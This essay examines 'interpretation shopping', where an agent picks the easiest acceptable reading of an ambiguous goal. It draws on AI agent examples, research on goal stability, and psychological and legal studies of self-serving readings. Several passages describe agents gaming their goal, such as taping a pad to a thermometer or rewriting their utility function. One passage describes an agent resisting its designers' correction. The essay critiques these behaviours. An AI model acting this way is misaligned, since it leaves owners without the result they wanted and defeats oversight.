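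Some philosophers would say that the readings are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If two options are tied, slightly improving one makes it the better option, but incomparable options may remain incomparable after such an improvement. On this view, the agent might be permitted to take any action that is best under some admissible reading, which allows all three actions in the warm room. Bales (2018) raises the problem that judging it indeterminate whether an action is permissible doesn't obviously help an agent choose, and notes that people with incomplete preferences face a similar problem.

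A rule that lets the agent pick any reading also has to prevent it from picking a new one each day. Suppose that on Monday it picks R1 and puts down a non-refundable deposit of 0.15 on heaters for the whole room. On Tuesday it picks R3 and tapes the pad to the thermometer. The result is worth 0.83 under R3 and −0.17 under the other two readings, which is 0.15 less under every reading than if it had used the pad on Monday. So the agent has a reason to stick to the reading it picked.

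### Ease as a tie-breaker

The third premise sounds harmless because ease is a good basis for choosing between two means to the same end. If two shops sell the same bread, you go to the nearer one. You can compare the two trips because you judge both by the same standard, which includes wanting bread and not wanting to walk far.

Two readings of a goal don't share a standard in this way. The 0.98 for warming the thermometer is a score under R3, and the 0.70 for heating the room is a score under R1. To prefer the first because it is higher, the agent would also need to want a high score under whatever goal it has, which isn't part of its original wish for a warm room. A rule of always taking the hardest reading would break ties just as well, and the agent would have heated the room. An agent that prefers the easiest reading to the hardest does so because it has already begun to value satisfaction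 for its own sake.

If an agent may always break ties between readings of its goal by choosing the easiest to satisfy, it will choose a trivial reading whenever one is admissible. But a goal guides action by ranking some outcomes above others, and a trivial reading ranks them all the same, so the agent would end up without a goal. If trivial readings were explicitly excluded, the agent would just choose the easiest remaining one.

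### Judging a change of goal by the present goal

Another objection to shopping appeals to stability. Most goals give an agent a motive to keep them unchanged, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) consider agents that can replace their own utility function at any step, and find that whether such an agent has this motive depends on how it evaluates the future.

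| Agent | Which goal it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee that a new goal would change its behaviour? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have at the time | Either way | Adopts a goal that every outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | Is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | Makes only changes that leave its behaviour just as good |

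Their example is a chess program that types its moves into a text interface. A bug also lets it type a command that replaces its goal with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic program uses the command. If it discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, its total score is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, the most that any goal could give it. The realistic program doesn't use the command, because it judges the future by its present goal of winning at chess and predicts that the command would make it play worse.

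A shopper compares goals by the score it would get from having them, as the hedonistic agent does, though it considers only admissible readings. In a forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a commenter writes the difference between the two kinds of agent as a difference between two sums:

$$E\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad E\sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

Here $V_{t_0}$ is the goal the agent has now and $V_t$ is the goal it will have at time $t$. An agent that maximises the first sum protects its present goal, while one that maximises the second would immediately change to a very easy goal if it could.

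*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that means-rationality, the adoption of suitable means to an end, does not require an agent to keep its goals. The paper claims that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it has not yet failed while it has the goal, and by the time it fails, the goal is no longer its own. The paper leaves aside ends-rationality, which concerns whether an agent has good reasons for its ends.

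A critic in the discussion adapts an example from Southan and colleagues. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says she is irrational if she decides not to press it, because at that point she still wants a blue wall and can see that she won't get one. Southan and colleagues' answer is that an agent normally shouldn't arrange to lack the means it will need later, but that there is an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent will never fail at a goal it still has.

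The exception is hard to defend. Suppose Marian sells her brushes on the first evening, and then an unforeseeable accident makes her forget about the wall. She never fails at a goal she still has, but selling the brushes was foolish for someone who wanted to paint a wall. If so, a decision can be irrational without any later failure, and the critic is right about the button. Even if Southan and colleagues are right, they have shown only that an agent may drop its goal, whereas a shopper claims to be pursuing the same one.

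The stability argument has a more serious weakness here, because an agent that hasn't settled on a reading has no current goal for judging the change. Everitt and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining utility functions on sequences of actions and percepts, so their agent can use its first goal to score any possible future.

Refusing any change that is worse under every admissible reading wouldn't save the argument, because it wouldn't stop the agent from adopting R3. That change is worse under R1 and R2 but better under R3, and the agent would first have to decide whether R3 should count in evaluating it.

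Once the agent has adopted R3, the stability argument makes things worse. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly specified goal, and that an agent whose goal would change as it learned would want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. The agent in the warm-room example would therefore have a reason to ignore the owner who comes home to a cold room and explains what "warm" meant.

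### The rule an agent would choose before the crisis

Before its picture of the world changed, the agent had a working goal and could have asked what rule it wanted its later self to follow if that goal ever needed restating. Shopping selects whichever reading will give the later self the highest score, but the earlier self wants a warm room and doesn't care about that score.

Suppose the earlier agent expects to end up with three readings like those in the warm room, and considers each equally likely to be the one it would endorse if it understood the new ontology. It can then compare rules by their expected value.

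| Rule for the later self | Expected value before the crisis |
|---|---|
| Adopt the easiest reading | 0.31 |
| Pick a reading at random | 0.53 |
| Follow the mixture rule | 0.70 |
| Find out which reading is right, then act on it | 0.86, less the cost of finding out |

The earlier agent would prefer the mixture rule to shopping, and would prefer asking the owner to either if the loss from asking were less than 0.16. It would choose shopping only if its goal had been to be satisfied with whatever goal it ended up with. This is the clearest sense in which shopping is a rational error, because the agent follows a rule it would have rejected by the standard it claims to keep.

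Programmers can also make the decision in advance, and de Blanc would have them do so by translating the goal before they turn the agent on. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, a forum post, attempts something like this for every universe that a string of binary digits can encode. In its example, an agent lives inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. The agent wants as many gliders as possible, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. The post extends this goal to other universes with a utility function that decodes any universe into a grid, finds the cells that follow the rules of the game, and counts the gliders among them.

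This agent would never have an ontological crisis, because its goal gives a value to every universe it can conceive of. The post claims that the choice of code matters little, since switching codes is equivalent to adjusting the probabilities of universes by a bounded factor. But the bound can be large, because it roughly doubles with each bit of the shortest program that translates one code into the other. For a 20-bit program, it is about a million. A commenter adds that most of the work may be getting the decoder to recognise gliders in physics, for instance when an ordinary computer is running the game. The programmers still have to choose a reading, but they have the advantage of choosing it before anyone knows how easy each one will be to satisfy.

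The argument from before the crisis may not apply to cases the old goal didn't settle, because the earlier self may have no preference about them. Someone who promises to look after every person in a district, without thinking about chimpanzees, may not mind whether her later self counts them as people. But she would have reason to mind a rule that rewarded her later self for finding as many such gaps as possible.

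An earlier self can also have good reasons to allow an easier goal. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that simplifies its goal to save storage. Suppose that remembering one clause of a complicated goal uses resources worth 0.01, and that the clause has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a difference worth 1. Keeping the clause gains only 0.001 on average, so the agent should drop it. Bostrom also mentions agents that adopt honouring earlier commitments as a final goal so that others will trust them to keep a bargain. In both cases, the agent has reason to make the change under its original goal.

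A later agent might ask why it should care what its earlier self would have chosen. If it admits that it has taken up a new goal, this argument can't show that the agent is wrong. But then the owner knows that the agent no longer intends to keep the room warm, and can make other arrangements, whereas the shopper still reports that it is keeping the room warm.

### Wanting what one can have

There is also an argument that an agent does better to choose the easier reading. If two goals are equally good and you can achieve only one of them, it seems perverse to choose the other and be disappointed.

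This argument has some force for people, whose lives may go better when they get what they want, although it is complicated by people who learn to want only what they can get. It has less force for agents in general. In the discussion of the timing problem, the paper's co-author observes that a person who abandons a goal may lower their own well-being, and so make a mistake about what is good for them, whereas an agent without well-being can't make that mistake. Likewise, such an agent is no better off satisfying an easy goal than missing a hard one. Its 0.98 under R3 only reflects how R3 ranks the outcomes, and doesn't mean that it is happier than an agent with 0.70 under R1.

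If the agent works for somebody else, its satisfaction also does nothing for that person. The owner of the room would be just as cold however satisfied the agent was with the thermometer reading.

An agent can often get the benefit of adopting an attainable goal by changing only its plans. Suppose the heater develops a fault, and heating the whole room now costs 1.30, more than success is worth. An agent that follows the mixture rule with equal weights switches to heating the corner, which still scores 0.57, and goes back to heating the whole room when someone repairs the heater. A shopper that has adopted R2 has no reason to go back, because a warm corner is now its whole goal.

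The defence succeeds in some cases. Suppose someone resolves to take up a creative hobby for her own enjoyment, with no preference for pottery over drawing, and finds that the pottery class is full but the drawing class has places. Joining the drawing class because it is easier to get into isn't an error, since either class would serve the purpose of her resolution and the trouble she saves is her own. Counting doodling in meetings as her hobby would be even easier, but it wouldn't serve that purpose.

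### Weights, units and stakes in the mixture rule

The mixture rule is the main alternative to shopping so far, but its weights can be hard to interpret. If the owner meant something definite by "warm", each weight is the probability that the owner meant that reading. But if nobody ever meant anything that would settle which reading is correct, it isn't clear what a weight of 1/3 is a probability of.

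A similar question comes up in the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, where one commenter doubts that a mathematical measure over universes can determine how much an agent should care about each one. The post's author replies that one can treat only the product of the measure and the utility function as meaningful. For readings, this would mean that only $w_r U_r$ matters. A weight of 1/2 on a reading that values success at 1 leads to the same behaviour as a weight of 1/4 on one that values success at 2, if costs scale in the same way. The weights then measure how much the agent cares about each reading, not how likely the reading is to be right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses a related problem in ethics, where people who think that moral claims express attitudes have to explain how anyone can be uncertain about them.

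This matters for interpretation shopping because evidence can correct the probability an agent assigns to a reading, but not how much the agent cares about it. An agent that chooses how much it cares about each reading can give R3 a weight of 0.9 and warm the thermometer while following the mixture rule exactly.

Equal weights don't prevent this, because they depend on how the agent counts its readings. Suppose it finds several versions of R3, such as "the needle points to the right" and "the display shows at least 20 degrees", and gives each the same weight as R1 and R2. With four versions, heating the corner becomes better than heating the whole room, and with eleven, warming the thermometer is best. An agent that did better under R3 could therefore shop by thinking of more ways to phrase it. Giving each group of similar readings a single share of the weight would help, but then somebody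 has to decide which readings are similar.

The second difficulty is comparing units across readings. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change which actions it favours, so no reading has a natural unit, but the mixture rule needs a common one. The warm-room figures assume that success is worth 1 under every reading. If every value under R3 were multiplied by a number between 3 and 10.5, the mixture rule with equal weights would favour heating the corner. Above 10.5, it would favour warming the thermometer.

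MacAskill and colleagues face the same problem with moral theories, which may not measure value in the same units. They argue that the right way to decide depends on whether the theories only rank options or also specify how much better one option is than another, and on whether those amounts are comparable between theories. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) adds that there are various reasonable ways to compare theories, which makes it hard to draw practical conclusions directly from moral uncertainty.

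Suppose the agent in the warm room knows only how each reading ranks the three actions. One method, which MacAskill and colleagues borrow from voting theory, gives an action a point for each alternative it beats under each reading. All three actions tie. Majority voting would produce a cycle, with no action beating both others, because two of the three readings prefer heating the whole room to warming the thermometer, two prefer warming the thermometer to heating the corner, and two prefer heating the corner to heating the whole room.

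If the readings also measure how much better one action is than another, but in units that can't be compared, the agent could use variance voting, which rescales each reading so that its values have the same spread and then averages them. Over these three actions, it gives 0.163 for heating the whole room, 0.156 for heating the corner and −0.319 for warming the thermometer, so heating the whole room barely wins. All three actions satisfy R3 and differ only in cost, so their values under R3 are close together, and the rescaling magnifies them about three times as much as the values under R1. A method meant to give every moral theory equal influence therefore also gives equal influence to nearly trivial readings, by magnifying small differences in cost.

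The third difficulty is that a reading with very high stakes can outweigh the others even if it is very unlikely to be correct. MacAskill and colleagues call this "fanaticism". Suppose the agent gives a weight of 1 in 1,000 to the reading "the whole street should be warm", under which success is worth 5,000, and divides the remaining weight equally among R1, R2 and R3. Heating the street costs 2. The mixture rule gives that plan a value of about 4.0, compared with 0.70 for heating the room, so the agent heats the street because of a reading it considers almost certainly wrong.

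Ordinary expected utility has the same weakness when an agent is uncertain about facts, since a tiny chance of an enormous prize can outweigh everything else. The agent could limit every reading to values between 0 and 1, but this would make a warm street worth no more than a warm corner, which is also a substantive claim about the goal. Shopping doesn't avoid the problem, because a shopper with the same list would also heat the street, and would count the 5,000 in full instead of dividing it by 1,000.

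## How people reinterpret goals they cannot reach

People often change a goal that they can't reach, in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose Ana resolves to run a marathon this year but injures her knee in March. She may decide that marathons are overrated and stop minding. Or she may still think that running a marathon matters, but decide that 42 kilometres of short runs spread over a month count as one.

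Ana's goal gives some value $u$ to every outcome in a set $G$, the outcomes that count as running a marathon, and zero to all others. In the first case she lowers $u$, and in the second she keeps $u$ the same and enlarges $G$. Both changes spare her the disappointment, so measuring only how she felt in December wouldn't distinguish them. Asking her whether she ran a marathon would, because she would say no if she had lowered $u$ and yes if she had enlarged $G$. Only the second change is interpretation shopping, but the best-known philosophy and experiments on goals people cannot reach are mostly about the first.

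### The fox and the grapes

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox can't reach some grapes and declares that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983), the political theorist Jon Elster calls this kind of change adaptive preference formation and discusses the problem it poses for utilitarianism. If a just society is one that satisfies people's wants, then the fox loses nothing by being excluded from the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for excluding him.

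The fox values the grapes less because he has formed a false belief about them, but he hasn't changed what counts as getting them. A fox who was interpretation shopping would count touching the lowest leaf of the vine as getting the grapes.

Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with character planning, in which a person knows which options are closed to her and deliberately shapes her wants so that she can satisfy them. Ana would be planning her character if she took up swimming and worked at enjoying it. According to *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011), Elster thinks that people who adapt tend to give up more than their circumstances require, whereas a planner can fit her wants exactly to what is possible. Adaptation also usually makes the unavailable options look worse, while planning makes the available ones look better.

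Elster objects to adaptive preferences partly because they undermine autonomy. He says autonomy is for desires "what judgment is for belief". A belief is in good order if the person reached it by judging the evidence well, and a desire is in good order if it is autonomous. After trying and rejecting several definitions of autonomy, he finally calls it a "mere residual", whatever is left after removing the desires that irrational mechanisms have shaped. Colburn points out that this is circular, because Elster uses autonomy to explain why adaptation is bad, but we have to know already that adaptation is bad to find out what autonomy is.

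Colburn also can't find a satisfactory line between adaptation and character planning in Elster's book. Elster writes that adaptation happens without the person's awareness, but so does most preference formation. Nobody consciously cultivates a wish to sleep at the end of the day, for example, and that wish doesn't threaten autonomy. Elster also suggests that drives shape adaptive preferences, while people who plan their character are guided by preferences about which preferences to have. Colburn responds with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she also wants to be rid of such disobedient wants. If the second want wins, a preference about her preferences has changed what she wants, yet she hardly seems more autonomous. Her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to the few options she had.

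Colburn's own answer is that adaptation works by covert influence. The explanation for a person's commitment is covert if it must stay hidden from her to remain the explanation. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of an ice-cream advert during a film, and a woman in the audience comes out wanting ice cream. If she finds out, she may drop the want or find her own reasons to keep it, but she can't go on wanting ice cream merely because of the frames. Similarly, the fox can't sincerely reject the grapes for their taste while knowing that he calls them sour because they are too high.

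People can use this to check their own readings. Ana can try saying, "I count a month of short runs as a marathon because otherwise I would have failed." If she no longer believes that the runs count, the explanation was covert. The agent in the warm room would pass the same check, because it compares attainable values openly and could announce that it chose the thermometer reading for being the easiest to satisfy. Colburn's account therefore explains what goes wrong when people shop for interpretations without noticing, but shopping openly needs a different objection.

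### In defence of some adaptive preferences

Some philosophers have replied that adaptive preferences are not always bad. The fox's mistake is believing that the grapes are sour when they are not. If he had just stopped wanting them, he would have had no false belief and no unsatisfied desire.

On a more careful defence, the preference is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Suppose a violinist loses her hearing, stops wanting to play in an orchestra and comes to love gardening. She has no reason to give up gardening just because deafness led her to it. Defenders of this view have to say how much reflection is enough. Nobody's preferences would pass if people had to know everything about every alternative, but if no reflection were required, even the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour would pass.

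Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worry less about autonomy than about adaptive preferences leading people away from things that are objectively good for them and holding back reform in poor countries. A girl who has never been allowed to go to school may say that she doesn't want to. Even if she endorses that preference on reflection, her endorsement is weak evidence, because her reflection may have adapted along with her wants.

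Colburn thinks adaptive preference formation is always covert and therefore always bad for autonomy, but his view is closer to the defenders' than this suggests. On his account, when a person learns where a preference came from and keeps it for her own reasons, the preference has a new explanation. If the violinist understands why she took up gardening and still loves it, both sides would accept her preference.

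The defence doesn't easily apply to interpretation shopping. The violinist gave up one goal and adopted another, and she doesn't claim that gardening is a way of playing in an orchestra. If she did, she would need a reason other than her love of gardening.

### Cognitive dissonance and its replication

Psychologists have often explained such changes by cognitive dissonance. According to this theory, a person who acts against her own attitudes feels an unpleasant tension and is motivated to remove it, usually by changing her attitude to match what she did.

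In a classic experiment published in 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do dull, repetitive tasks, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, the students paid $1 rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger and Carlsmith's explanation was that $20 was enough to justify a small lie but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 came to believe what they had said.

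These students changed their opinion of the tasks, which is closer to what the fox did than to what the second Ana did. If they also had a goal of being honest, they kept its meaning and changed their opinion to fit it, since calling a task enjoyable isn't a lie if you enjoyed it. An interpretation shopper would have kept their original opinion of the tasks and decided that a lie told for a psychologist doesn't count as lying.

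Later researchers turned this into a standard procedure called induced compliance, in which participants write an essay against their own view. In the high-choice version, the researchers stress that participants are free to refuse. In the low-choice version they don't, so participants can tell themselves that they had to write the essay. Dissonance theory predicts that the high-choice group will change their attitudes more.

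Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction in many laboratories, with a design based on an earlier experiment by Croyle and Cooper. People who wrote against their own view under high choice did not change their attitudes significantly more than people who did so under low choice. The result held when the researchers varied which data they excluded and how they measured attitudes, and it did not depend on differences between the laboratories. They conclude that the results call into question whether induced compliance "provides robust evidence for cognitive dissonance".

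People who wrote against their own view changed their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay. The first group may simply have been persuaded by their own arguments, which would not require any tension between attitude and behaviour.

The effect of choice in the essay procedure has not replicated. This gives us less reason to trust Festinger and Carlsmith's result, because a large payment and a lack of choice are supposed to work in the same way, by giving people an excuse. The replication did not test their experiment directly, since nobody was offered $1 or $20 to mislead anyone.

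*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, discusses evidence from outside the laboratory, including studies of military conscription, fraternity hazing and failed prophecies. Failed prophecies are the closest of these to interpretation shopping. In the famous account from *When Prophecy Fails*, which Festinger co-wrote, a group expected a great flood, and when it didn't come, they announced that their faith had prevented it. They kept the prophecy but changed what would count as its coming true. However, a prophecy is a prediction rather than a goal, and the commentary draws on new archival work about the book, so the famous account may need revising.

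### Do people come to prefer what they chose?

Psychologists have also studied whether choosing something makes people like it more, beginning with an experiment by Jack Brehm in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated similarly, and then rate everything again. Ratings tend to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one, a pattern called the spreading of alternatives. This would be another way of changing an option's value without reinterpreting a goal.

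Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the procedure can produce this pattern even if nobody's preferences change, because ratings are imprecise and a choice gives additional information about what the person already liked.

Suppose someone rates each of two posters 5 out of 10. The ratings are rough, and her true liking for each poster is equally likely to be 4 or 6, independently of the other. She then chooses the poster she likes better, or either one if she likes them equally. When she rates the posters again, her ratings are exact.

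| True liking of the two posters | Second rating of the chosen poster | Second rating of the rejected poster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 and 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 and 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

On average, her rating of the chosen poster rises from 5 to 5.5 and her rating of the rejected one falls from 5 to 4.5, although her liking for both stayed the same. An experimenter can measure how much of this spread between the ratings comes from the flaw by having a second group rate the posters twice and choose only afterwards. In the example, that group would show the same one-point spread before choosing. Only a larger spread in the first group would be evidence that choosing changes what people like.

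Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's general proof is mathematically incorrect, although they can recover a version of the result. The old procedure is still flawed, since the poster example shows that a spread can appear without any change in liking. They give the traditional view more support by pointing out that researchers have also found spreading in designs that should not have the flaw. One is blind choice, where participants choose without seeing the options and so reveal nothing about which one they like.

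Experiments on choice blindness, in which the experimenter tricks people into thinking they chose an option they had rejected, offer further support. Johansson (2013) presents one such result, in answer to Chen and Risen, as evidence that choices can affect later preferences. So choosing probably does change what people like to some extent, but we can't tell how much from the classic experiments.

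### After a bad result

Elster's fox changed his mind about the grapes after he failed to reach them. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,304 participants on how people value a goal after an initial failure. Participants received good or poor feedback at random. The feedback was about a practice trial of a cognitive test in five experiments and about academic performance in the other. Randomizing it matters because people who really are bad at tests may always have cared less about them.

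*Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, in Scientific American, describes research that tested the fable of the fox and the sour grapes against the opposite idea, that failure makes success look more attractive. The results supported the fable, as people who got poor feedback dismissed the value of future goals.

Their measure relied on people's predictions of how they would feel, which fits the first process, lowering the value of the goal, but doesn't rule out the second, reinterpreting it. A participant may have wanted a good score because she wants to be clever. After a bad result, she might care less about being clever, or she might care as much as ever and decide that this kind of test doesn't measure it. In both cases she would expect less happiness from a top score, but in the second she has reinterpreted "being clever" so that the bad result no longer counts against her. To separate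 the two, the experimenters would have had to ask what she thinks the test measures and whether she still considers herself clever.

People also seem to adjust their wants before anything has happened. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports two studies in which people adjusted their judgments of how desirable a future event would be. The events were social and political outcomes that participants weren't responsible for, so they had no failure of their own to explain away. This again is a change in value, since participants were judging how desirable an outcome was, not whether they had achieved it.

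### Kunda's limit on wanted conclusions

The experiments are better evidence of what people come to want than of how they would decide that short runs are a marathon. Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) is more useful for the second question. Kunda proposes that people's motives affect which strategies they use to recall, construct and evaluate beliefs. People who want to be accurate tend to use the strategies they consider most appropriate, and people who want a particular conclusion tend to use those most likely to lead to it.

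She also writes that people are more likely to arrive at conclusions they want to arrive at, but only as far as they can construct "seemingly reasonable justifications" for them. Her subject is belief in general, but the account extends naturally to beliefs about what a goal meant. Ana can persuade herself that a month of short runs counts as a marathon because the distances add up to one, but she would struggle to persuade herself that watching a marathon on television counts.

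This looks very like a test of admissibility. Let $J(r)$ be the strength of the best justification that a person can construct for the reading $r$, and let $j$ be the weakest justification that she would accept. A motivated reasoner then behaves roughly as if she chose

$$r^* = \arg\max_r V(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(r) \ge j$$

which is interpretation shopping with $J$ as the test of fit. It would also explain why people rarely end up with completely trivial goals, since it is hard to justify a reading on which anything at all would have been a success.

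The correspondence is imperfect because the test depends on who takes it. De Blanc's mismatch measure gives a reading the same score whoever calculates it, but Ana's $J$ depends on how inventive she is. A cleverer person can have more admissible readings of the same vow, even if she knows no more about what she meant by it.

Her wishes also affect the test itself. Suppose three considerations favour counting short runs as a marathon and three count against it. An even-handed person who recalls each with probability 0.6 will recall an average of 1.8 on each side. If Ana recalls the favourable ones with probability 0.8 and the unfavourable ones with probability 0.4, she will recall an average of 2.4 in favour and 1.2 against. On average she recalls as many considerations as the even-handed person, and all of them are good ones, but the easy reading looks twice as well supported as the demanding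 one.

In the warm room example, the shopper chose among readings that had already passed a fixed test of fit. In Kunda's account, how easily a reading can be satisfied also influences whether it passes. Her limit would therefore exclude absurd readings but do much less to separate a sound reading from a merely arguable one. It should work best where the goal leaves little to argue about. If Ana had vowed to finish an official race by October, she would have had to admit that she hadn't, and might then have decided that she didn't care.

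### Learning that something valued is not fundamental

An injured knee stops Ana from reaching her goal, and a high vine stops the fox. People can also become unable to pursue a goal because their picture of the world changes, as happens to de Blanc's agent. Wei Dai's forum post *Ontological crisis in humans* describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world consists of everyday objects until a prankster replaces it with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes objects such as coins and sofas as input, so it crashes when it is given particles.

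Wei Dai thinks that people are in a similar position. Our everyday models treat ourselves, other people and inanimate matter as basic kinds of thing, and we picture pain as if it were a label attached to a person, but physics contains no such labels. We keep functioning because we keep the old model, along with the values that refer to it, and consult physics only in the few situations where it gives better predictions. Wei Dai calls this "rather clever", since nobody has to work out which movements of particles amount to pain. He doubts that it would still work if people could copy themselves many times or merge their minds.

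When people do have to confront the change, they respond differently. A commenter on the post gives the example of free will, which many people understand as something beyond physics. Faced with evidence that humans are physical systems, some people deny the evidence. Others revise their idea of free will so that a physical system can have it, and keep valuing it. This revision could be interpretation shopping or honest translation, depending on whether they would have accepted the new reading if it had been less comfortable.

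People can also choose a reading of their goals that is impossible to satisfy. Arbital suggests this as an explanation for the angst some people feel when they contemplate a universe of mere atoms. Human desires evolved together with particular ways of representing the world, such as representing other people through empathy. A picture of atoms doesn't trigger those desires, so a person who believes that reality consists only of atoms may conclude that nothing in it matters. Like the agent that cares only about diamonds of fundamental carbon, she then has a goal that her world can't satisfy. Ease therefore can't be the only influence on how people reinterpret what they value.

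Wei Dai considers losing one's faith in God a mild ontological crisis, because a world of gods, people and matter isn't very different from a world of people and matter. A commenter's reply suggests that it can be worse. Suppose a believer ranks avoiding God's displeasure above everything else. Almost any two actions differ at least slightly in how likely they are to displease God, so her other preferences hardly ever affect what she does. When she stops believing, she suddenly has to rely on them.

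A second post by Wei Dai, *Beware Selective Nihilism* (2012), warns against responding to such a crisis by discarding values one at a time. His example is physical continuity, the idea that a person survives only if the same body goes on existing. A typical person would hesitate to step into a teleporter that scans and destroys her body and builds a copy elsewhere. Yudkowsky had argued from quantum physics that fundamental particles have no lasting identity, and Wei Dai took him to conclude that we should stop caring about physical continuity. But happiness and pain don't appear in fundamental physics either, and nobody proposed to stop caring about them.

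Yudkowsky replied that he still valued continuity, but now understood it as the continuity of a pattern or of a chain of causes, because the version based on particles had turned out to be nonsense. In the terms used for Ana, Wei Dai accused him of lowering $u$ to zero, and he answered that he had changed $G$ instead.

Another commenter defended treating continuity and pain differently, arguing that something need not be fundamental as long as it can be explained in terms of what is. Pain presumably can be, but some claims about physical continuity make no sense in quantum mechanics. Wei Dai replied that this ruled out only one definition of physical continuity. People already agree about which ordinary objects are continuations of which earlier ones, so continuity may have a more complicated definition, just as pain must.

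Wei Dai's argument seems the stronger one in this exchange. Someone who drops a value should be able to give a reason that doesn't count equally against the values she keeps. If a man decides that courage doesn't matter because it is only neurons firing, but still cares about his comfort, then neurons can't be his real reason. He may find comfort easier to get. If we look at courage alone, he has devalued it, as the fox devalued the grapes. But if his larger goal is to live well, he has kept that goal and changed what counts as reaching it to something easier.

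Yudkowsky gave an argument from physics for his reading, and nothing in the exchange shows that he chose it because it was easier to satisfy. But it is easier to satisfy, because if continuity means continuity of pattern, a person can survive a teleporter, or being frozen and later revived, as long as the pattern is intact. That is a reason to recheck his argument, but not evidence that it is wrong.

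Wei Dai recommends keeping all our apparent values until we understand better how to handle such crises, because a person who wrongly discards one may live without it for so long that she can no longer recover it. Keeping them all makes it harder to live well. Someone who values both physical and psychological continuity has to refuse the teleporter and also a gradual treatment that would leave her body intact but turn her into a very different person. If physical continuity turns out not to matter, she will have turned down a safe way to travel.

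## Self-serving readings of rules, contracts and instructions

Ana harms nobody else if she counts a month of short runs as a marathon. But when someone picks a convenient reading of a rule, contract or instruction, another person, such as a creditor, patient or parent, may lose out. That person can object or go to court, so the law has had centuries to develop defences against self-serving readings. Laboratory experiments give some idea of how strongly people are drawn to convenient readings.

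### One case file, two sides

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested whether people interpret the same evidence in favour of their own side. According to Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), each pair of participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had the same file. Each guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming within $5,000, and named the settlement they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without agreement. If they failed to settle, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied.

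The experimenters told some participants their roles before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Both groups knew their roles while bargaining, so arguing hard for their own side would not by itself explain the difference. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and got largely the same results.

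This bias is hard to avoid by trying. In earlier work with the same case, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested 49 pairs of business students and found that having each side write down the weaknesses in its own case before bargaining did work.

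| | No prompt | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's predicted award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see. But their explanation, that people neglect the evidence against their own side unless something directs their attention to it, fits the other findings. Extra information alone doesn't help. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that bargainers with more background information had more self-serving ideas of what was fair, perhaps because they had more to select from.

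### Which experiments involve a choice of reading

The motorcycle case was mostly a dispute about facts, and a person can be wrong about who caused an accident without misreading any rule. An older experiment by Messick and Sentis, which Babcock and colleagues describe, comes closer to choosing a reading. Participants heard that they and another person had worked on a task, one for 7 hours and the other for 10, and that the one who worked 7 hours got $25. They had to say how much the one who worked 10 hours should get. Those who had worked 10 hours said $35.24 on average, and those who had worked 7 said $30.29.

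"Fair pay" has at least two readings here. Equal pay per hour gives the ten-hour worker $10 \times 25/7 = \$35.71$, and equal pay per person gives $25. The first group's average almost matches equal hourly pay, while the second group's is close to the midpoint of the two, $30.36. The averages don't show what any individual thought, but they are what one would expect if nearly everyone who had worked longer took "fair" to mean equal hourly pay and only about half of the others did.

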